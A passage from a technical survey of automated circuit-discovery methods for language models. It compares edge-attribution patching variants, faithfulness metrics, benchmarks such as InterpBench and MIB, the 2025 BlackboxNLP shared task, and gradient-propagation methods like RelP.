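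### Blending inputs or activations

The sigmoid example changes one quantity and holds the rest of the model fixed, as activation patching does. EAP-IG changes the prompt's embeddings, so every component changes at once. When it measures the gradient at a late head, the earlier heads have already responded to the blended prompt. Its scores are therefore not integrated gradients of an edge's exact effect, and more steps wouldn't make them converge to that effect.

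Marks and colleagues (2024) blend activations instead, keeping the clean prompt and setting a component's output to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values. This is closer to what activation patching does, but changing an early component alters all the later ones, so each layer needs separate runs. For GPT-2 small, the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers would need 25 × 5 = 125 runs, compared with 5 for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower version produced circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, their own method. A third version, which blends the activations of all components in the same run, did worse on every task except IOI.

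Blended embeddings have their own drawback, since no real token lies halfway between "Mary" and "John". *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* suggests that these blends are abnormal inputs, and that this explains the curved responses on edges from the embeddings.

The points in between may also matter less than the theory implies. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging only two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG did better than this on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. In the sigmoid example, the two-gradient average would be −0.43, about half the true change but large enough that the component wouldn't look unimportant. Much of the benefit of EAP-IG could therefore come from not relying on the clean prompt alone.

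### From edge scores to a working circuit

Keeping the highest-scoring edges can produce a circuit with broken paths. Suppose a head's output edge ranks 50th but its best input edge ranks 400th. A circuit of the top 100 edges includes the output edge but none of the input edges, so the head receives only corrupted inputs and passes on nothing from the clean prompt. Researchers delete such heads, which can leave later heads without inputs too.

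Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem with a greedy search. It starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. This connects every component in the circuit to the output, although some may still lack a path from the input. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the right answer, which a complete account of the behaviour should include.

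They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompt and 1 is its performance on the clean prompt. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave an apple to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6, while circuits from exact effects quickly pass 0.8 |
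| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → "42" or later | EAP-IG is about 0.1 ahead in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 ahead at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
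| Word categories | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | With 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway, and EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

EAP-IG was also at least as good as EAP in GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. But it doesn't remove all of the error, since circuits built from the exact effects of edges did much better on IOI. In the last row, the EAP-IG circuit outperformed every circuit built from exact effects. That result needs some caution, because Hanna and colleagues suspect the circuit may have scored so highly by leaving out heads that hurt performance.

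### Why overlap stopped being enough

Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a hand-found one and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than had 51%. Overlap counts all components and edges equally, but a circuit can depend entirely on one of them. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit found from exact effects than EAP-IG circuits did. They were still far less faithful, because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

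They also tested whether overlap between two circuits shows that a model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. They built circuits for nine tasks, including two variants of greater-than and the reverse of the capital task, and ran each circuit on the other eight tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Much of this correlation came from easy cases, where circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded.

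Moderate overlap was much less informative about whether one task's circuit would work on another. The circuits for capitals and word categories had an overlap of 0.58. The word-category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on word categories. Two variants of greater-than had a similar overlap of 0.64, but faithfulness was high in both directions. A single overlap figure can't show that faithfulness differs by direction. The larger word-category circuit probably contained more of what other tasks needed.

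Conmy and colleagues had already measured the KL divergence of circuits of different sizes on one task, but they mainly tested whether methods recovered known circuits. After Hanna and colleagues' results, faithfulness at a given circuit size became a standard way to compare methods. Researchers can measure it on tasks that nobody has analysed by hand, and they can't improve their score by reproducing a mistake in the reference circuit. But a circuit can be highly faithful without the negative heads, so overlap with a good reference circuit still provides some evidence about missing parts. Researchers now also have more methods to compare, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms into one software library with a shared set of tests.

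### Circuits that differ by token position

A head may do different things at different positions in a prompt. In the Python task, researchers who found the circuit by hand had identified a head with two functions at two positions, but ACDC treated the head as one component and couldn't separate its functions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding up an edge's scores over positions can also misrank edges. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, and an edge with a small effect everywhere can outrank one that is essential at a single position.

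They measured both problems for EAP on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores of opposite sign from cancelling changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total effect across positions, changed 17.5%. Applying the same ranking rule to different samples of prompts changed less than 4%.

Their method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that carry information between positions through attention. To score these added edges, it replaces one query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there. This avoids the saturation problem inside the head, as AtP\* does.

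Prompts of different lengths need an extra step, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then sum the scores within each pair of spans and average these sums over the prompts. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose and apply the labels. On the greater-than task, it first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, which made small circuits less faithful. When the researchers also gave it the tokens with large gradients, it separated the last two digits, and the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

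They tested the method on IOI, greater-than and a pronoun task, using GPT-2 small and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Position-aware circuits predicted the same next token as the full model with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and with orders of magnitude fewer on greater-than. Part of this reduction is built into the comparison, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every position, even where the edge does nothing.

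The method has many more edges to score. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 position-specific edges instead of 32,491, and Llama 3 has about 26 million. The labelled spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues analysed IOI prompts that name Mary first separately from those that name John first.

### EAP-GP and the choice of path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that many of the steps along a straight path are wasted. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was almost zero in the first and last fifths of the path between the clean and corrupted values, so with only five steps, some of the points contribute almost nothing to the average.

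To choose each new point, EAP-GP measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation, and moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. It then averages the gradients at the points it visited and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, as EAP-IG does. The table shows results for circuits with 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges.

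| Method | IOI faithfulness | Greater-than faithfulness | Time on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

EAP-GP made a large gain on IOI, where EAP-IG had done little better than EAP. On greater-than and gender bias, there was little room for improvement, and EAP-GP was only about two percentage points ahead of EAP-IG. EAP-GP took almost five times as long because it has to compute the path as well as the gradients.

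The reason for the improvement is less clear. The metric really does change little along a flat part of a straight path, so including that part is not in itself an error. In the sigmoid example, the estimate needed the low slopes at 5 and 3 to get the right total. If all the points had been on the steep part, where the slope is about 0.2, the estimate would have been −1.6, almost twice the true change. Integrated gradients can follow a curved path and still give scores with the right total, but only by multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so its scores are not guaranteed to have the right total.

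This needn't make its circuits worse, since edges are chosen by rank, and Zhang and colleagues judged the method by faithfulness. But using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, which they attribute partly to unstable gradients near the corrupted end. They compared EAP-GP only with EAP and EAP-IG, not with the average of the clean and corrupted gradients, which takes much less compute and nearly matched EAP-IG in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

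## Faithfulness scores and shared benchmarks, 2023–2025

Since 2024, researchers have often preferred one circuit-discovery method to another because its circuits were a few percentage points more faithful. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that small changes to the test can shift a single circuit's score by much more than that. Researchers can address this by testing methods on models whose circuit is known in advance, or by fixing the details of the faithfulness test so that every method is at least scored the same way.

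### One circuit, many scores

To measure faithfulness, an experimenter has to choose:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

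Miller and colleagues' main example is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges, but they measured their reported 87% by replacing whole heads outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the scores were substantially higher. When they ablated edges separately at each token position, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit usually gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the whole model did. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the scores.

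The score also depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues took the averages first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores were also higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement averages.

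An average can also hide large errors. A circuit that recovers 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the rest averages 100% without matching the model on any of them. The IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model had almost no preference on those prompts, so the denominator was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its corrupted prompts name an athlete from a different sport. Ablating the entire model with average values left it with about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. With values from corrupted prompts, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values supply the wrong sport. A low score with corrupted values could therefore mean that the wrong information outweighed the correct information from the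 circuit. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where recall happens, so the result doesn't refute their claim.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced the Tracr models Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. It translates programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.

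One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it works in two steps:

1. An MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to and including the current position, giving 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In this model, 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the result.

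Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. The attention head also reads the input directly, but only for each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing this edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys information the head needs. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. That is right for zero ablation, but their main searches used corrupted values, so ACDC appeared to do badly on both of their Tracr programs. Miller and colleagues removed the edges that aren't needed with corrupted values from the correct circuits, and adapted the two competing methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

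They conclude that defining a task requires choosing an ablation as well as a set of prompts. On IOI, zero ablation suits studying how the model decides to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits studying how it picks the right name once it has decided to output one. This is a reasonable way to resolve some of the disagreements, but it doesn't explain why a circuit's score should change when only the number of prompts in the average changes.

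Testing a method on a compiled model can show that it misses a mechanism that is certainly there, but is much weaker evidence of how it will perform on ordinary models. Tracr's transformers have no layer normalisation, so they can't reproduce the self-repair or the gradient errors that normalisation causes. Their variables also occupy separate dimensions, whereas trained models seem to store many pieces of information in the same ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this leaves the unused components at zero.

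### Trained models with a known circuit

InterpBench is a collection of small trained transformers with known circuits, which Gupta and colleagues designed to be closer to ordinary models. The training method they started from never intervened on components outside the intended circuit. Suppose a component in the circuit correctly computes 3x + 2, while one outside it adds x to the output and another subtracts x. The last two cancel, so the model passes every training test, but removing either one changes its answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also intervening on components outside the circuit during training.

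Gupta and colleagues trained the models until these tests succeeded on every validation example. In the 16 models they examined most closely, swapping the activations of components outside the circuit or replacing them with averages had little effect. Replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) did have an effect for some components. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, but they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

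InterpBench's models look more natural than Tracr's. In the example shown in the paper, the weights have a distribution close to that of an ordinarily trained transformer. The paper also reports accuracy after ablating the components that ACDC rejected in all three kinds of model. The results for InterpBench models correlated more closely with those for ordinarily trained models than Tracr's did.

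On the 16 models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to switch off. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison had found no clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect agreement. If so, plain EAP's poor performance could be partly a side effect of that training.

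Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results in the largest ones. Plain EAP is at least a partial counterexample, because it did badly on InterpBench but produced some of the most faithful circuits in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, as the results below show. Each InterpBench model performs only one algorithm, so the collection can't test whether a method separates a behaviour from everything else a language model does.

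### How MIB scores a method

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardises the faithfulness test. Mueller and colleagues chose four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well, which left 11 combinations of model and task.

| Task | Example | Corrupted prompt | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
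| IOI | Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick offers a nail to someone | Bob offers the nail | All four |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | Different numbers | Llama |
| Multiple choice | A question that states an object's colour and then asks for it | Different answer letters or order | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| Science, easy | A school science question with four options | Different answer letters or order | Gemma, Llama |
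| Science, challenge | A harder question of the same kind | Different answer letters or order | Llama |

Every prompt has fixed corrupted counterparts, so researchers can't improve a score by choosing more convenient ones. Part of the test data is also private, and researchers upload their circuits or edge scores to an online leaderboard that evaluates them on it. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public data. The private sets for IOI and for the two kinds of arithmetic have 1,000 prompts each, but the one for the multiple-choice task has only 50.

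MIB measures faithfulness on a scale much like the one that Hanna and colleagues used:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

A single circuit's score depends on its size, so MIB evaluates each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Let k be the share of edges in the circuit. The two benchmark scores are

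CPR = area under f(Cₖ) as k goes from 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(Cₖ)| over the same range

Earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers wanted circuits that perform the task well, and others wanted circuits that behave like the model, including the parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues introduced a separate score for each goal, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) for the first and the circuit-model distance (CMD) for the second.

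Suppose faithfulness is 0.2 for circuits so small that their size is almost 0, 0.8 at half of the edges and 1.0 for the full model. Joining the points with straight lines gives

CPR = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70

The distances from 1 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so

CMD = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30

If the middle value is 1.8 instead of 0.8, the half-size circuit favors the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. CPR rises to 1.20, which looks like an improvement, but CMD doubles to 0.60 because the distances are now 0.8, 0.8 and 0. With only three points, the exact CMD depends on how we connect them. A straight line from 0.2 to 1.8 passes through 1, and measuring the area between that line and 1 would give a CMD of 0.40.

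Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Because k is on a linear scale, circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the area. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores a method would get if its circuits had zero faithfulness with half of the edges or fewer. A method could have zero faithfulness with up to 1% of the edges, match the model from 2% onwards, and still have a CMD of about 0.01. Researchers who want circuits small enough to study by hand therefore need the faithfulness curve as well as the area.

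MIB builds separate circuits for the two metrics, selecting the edges with the highest signed attribution scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. Selecting by signed score leaves out edges that work against the right answer, which is why CPR can be far above 1. The best baseline reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, so its circuits scored far higher than the full model.

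### Where the refined methods did not win

The table gives CMD scores on the public test data; lower scores are better. EAP-IG-inputs is the version of EAP-IG that blends the embeddings of the two prompts. EAP-IG-activations blends activations layer by layer and is slower.

| Task and model | Random | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
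| IOI, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science (easy), Gemma | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science (easy), Llama | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
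| Science (challenge), Llama | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs was the best method on average across CPR and CMD. But on CMD, plain EAP was at least as good in seven of the 11 cases while using about a fifth of the compute. The large gain from integrated gradients came from one case, IOI in Qwen.

Some of the small differences aren't reliable. On the private data, plain EAP's score for multiple choice in Qwen went from 0.07 to 0.12, which put it behind EAP-IG-inputs. For easy science questions in Llama, plain EAP's score went from 0.11 to 0.20, while EAP-IG-inputs stayed at about 0.10.

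EAP-IG-inputs had a clearer advantage on CPR, where it beat plain EAP in all 11 cases, though other methods beat it in some of them. On IOI in GPT-2, scoring edges by their exact effects gave a CPR of 2.30, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On multiple choice in Llama, a method that scores neurons instead of edges reached 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. The neuron method had a poor CMD of 0.33 on that task, so its circuits favoured the right answer strongly but didn't behave much like the model.

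Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer to contain a known IOI circuit and tested how well each method recovered the circuit's edges. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG-activations 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs had the best overall faithfulness but the lowest score of the three here, though only by a small margin and in only one model. This test is the only part of the circuit track that directly tests completeness.

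The choice of ablation affected the results as Miller and colleagues would predict. MIB evaluates circuits with values from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same values to score edges, but 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with Li and Janson's optimal constants. On the known circuit, averages and optimal constants scored 0.78 and 0.77, slightly better than corrupted values. MIB is therefore a fair comparison of methods that aim to predict the effects of the ablation it uses, but a poor way to decide which ablation is best.

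Mueller and colleagues also tested uniform gradient sampling, which considers many edges together instead of scoring them one at a time, and learns the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. It did well on IOI, with a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 and Qwen, but worse on multiple choice in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.20. An 80-gigabyte GPU did not have enough memory to run it on the two larger models.

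Edin and colleagues also used MIB's circuit track to test GIM, their modified-gradient method. A separate track tests methods for finding individual variables inside a model. In that track, the features learned by sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight methods from three teams on the circuit track. No method led on both scores in the November 2025 standings. The leaderboard stayed open for further submissions.

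Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, hoping that the methods' errors would partly cancel. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores and applies edge pruning, a slower method that trains a value between 0 and 1 for each edge while trying to preserve the model's behaviour with few edges. These values have no sign, so they took the signs from the original scores or from a further gradient calculation. Their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. The table shows CPR on the private data.

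| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

About three-quarters of the hybrid's gain came from the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2. The hybrid's average circuit-model distance (CMD) was 0.03, compared with 0.04 for EAP-IG-inputs in Mueller and colleagues' private results. Nearly all of that difference came from the 50 multiple-choice questions. The ensembles mostly found circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, but there is little evidence that these circuits behave more like the model.

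Another team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Arad and colleagues report that this method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Scoring edges by their exact effects led to a similar gap between the two models. Success on IOI in GPT-2, the field's standard test case, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they choose edges. They had noticed that some edges appear to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. Across ten samples, this happened for 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% on multiple choice in Qwen.

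To filter out these edges, they draw ten new datasets from the training prompts, with replacement, and score every edge on each dataset. They then compute

average score ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10

and keep an edge only if this whole range lies on one side of a threshold. With a threshold of zero, an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the range is −0.011 to 0.051, so they would drop the edge. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation between resampled datasets already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's average score, and dividing it by √10 makes the range too narrow. With enough resamples, almost every edge would pass.

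On the validation data, filtering out edges with unstable signs raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task tested, but made CMD worse in four. On IOI in Qwen, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Filtering therefore seems to help when the goal is to collect edges that support the right answer, but it can remove edges the circuit needs to match the model.

For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues instead reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, because choosing by absolute score can include too many negative ones. They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. On the public test data, this combination improved CMD in four of six cases, mostly by tiny amounts, such as from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 on IOI. The best share of positive edges differed between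 models and tasks, so they had to tune it each time. Their shared-task entry, which combined all three techniques, matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG-inputs in most cases but did worse on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total edge scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were barely more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are still too far from the edges' true importance, which limits how much better edge selection can help until the scores improve.

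## Changing how gradients are propagated, RelP and GIM, 2025

EAP-IG improves on a single gradient by averaging several, which multiplies the compute. RelP and GIM, both from 2025, keep the single backward pass of attribution patching (AtP) but change some of the slopes it uses. A backward pass starts at the metric and moves towards the input, multiplying by the slope of each operation on the way. Both methods replace the slopes of a few operations, such as layer normalisation, whose slopes are often misleading. RelP is meant to estimate the exact effects of single components more accurately, while GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several redundant parts together, which can be very different from the effects of changing them one at a time.

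### Layer-wise relevance propagation

RelP, short for relevance patching, uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for finding the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. LRP starts with the output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 adds up contributions of 4 and 2, its inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. A component's relevance is its activation multiplied by a propagation coefficient, ρ, which is used in place of the gradient.

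For a layer that only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, the simplest LRP rule gives the same coefficient as the gradient. In other operations, gradients can break conservation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list a rule for each:

- Layer normalisation: hold the normalisation factor constant. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the metric is the sum of the results, 1.4. Stretching the stream doesn't change this sum, so the activations multiplied by their gradients add up to 0. With a constant factor, the relevances are 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.
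- Activation functions: GELU, the function in GPT-2's neurons, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule holds this factor constant.
- Attention: hold the attention weights constant, so that relevance passes through the values but not through the queries and keys.
- Gates: the MLP layers of many newer models multiply two numbers computed from the same input. The gradient gives each number full credit for the product, so the total doubles. The rule halves it.

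RelP then uses the AtP formula with ρ in place of the gradient:

estimate of I(n) = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · ρ(n)

Like AtP, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Conservation doesn't guarantee better estimates of patching effects. If a patch changes a GELU's input from 1 to 0, the output falls from 0.84 to 0. The gradient estimates a change of −1.08, while the LRP rule gives exactly −0.84. But if the patch changes the input from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.11, and the gradient's estimate of 1.08 is much closer than the rule's 0.84. The rule is exact for a change to zero, but activation patching usually replaces one nonzero value with another, so the case for RelP has to come from experiments.

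### RelP compared with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The corrupted prompts swapped the two names, and the metric was the logit difference. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
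|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
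| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's estimates correlated better than AtP's with the exact effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where AtP's estimates were almost unrelated to the exact effects. For attention outputs, AtP already had a correlation of at least 0.87 in six models, which left little room for improvement, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A single model isn't enough to tell whether size was the reason, but this result does make the results for smaller models weak evidence about larger ones.

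A few large errors can account for a very low Pearson correlation. Nanda had already found that AtP fails on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, and RelP's estimates for that layer were visibly closer to the exact effects. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that are all half the right size would still score 1. RelP's biggest gains were for the residual stream and whole MLP layers, which have few enough components that Kramár and colleagues recommend measuring them directly. The test didn't include AtP\*.

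RelP improved the estimates for the residual stream in every model. Kramár and colleagues had expected this improvement from treating the normalisation factor as constant, but RelP also changed the rule for activation functions, so the test doesn't show how much each rule contributed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but didn't use it. It could have caused serious errors on IOI, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name movers, and this route would get no credit if attention weights were held constant.

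They also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few more interpretable parts. They chose the features using 300 examples and tested the circuits on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which needs ten backward passes. When the circuits consisted of neurons instead of features, RelP's were somewhat more faithful. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half.

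Later studies have mostly used RelP to score neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) held attention weights constant and still found that RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all subject-verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Constant attention weights may do less harm on this task than on IOI. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. This overlap is reassuring, but both methods rely on gradients and could miss the same neurons.

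### Self-repair inside the softmax

RelP still estimates the effect of changing one component. Edin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity to estimate when components are redundant, and they found a source of redundancy inside single attention heads. Suppose a head gives three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first position's matching score moves all the attention to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

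Edin and colleagues call this effect "attention self-repair." It is an OR gate like the one in the first section, but the softmax creates it without any backup head.

The gradient misses these scores too. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j and gⱼ the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the matching score is

slope for score j = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ)

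If the metric is the head's output, the g values in the example are 1, 1 and 0. For the first position, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)) = 0. Raising the first score moves weight from the second position to the first in equal amounts, so their effects on the output cancel. The zero slope also stops the backward pass from crediting earlier components that helped produce the score.

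The softmax correction in AtP\* wouldn't solve this problem, because it recomputes the attention weights exactly after a patch, and the exact effect of changing either score alone is zero.

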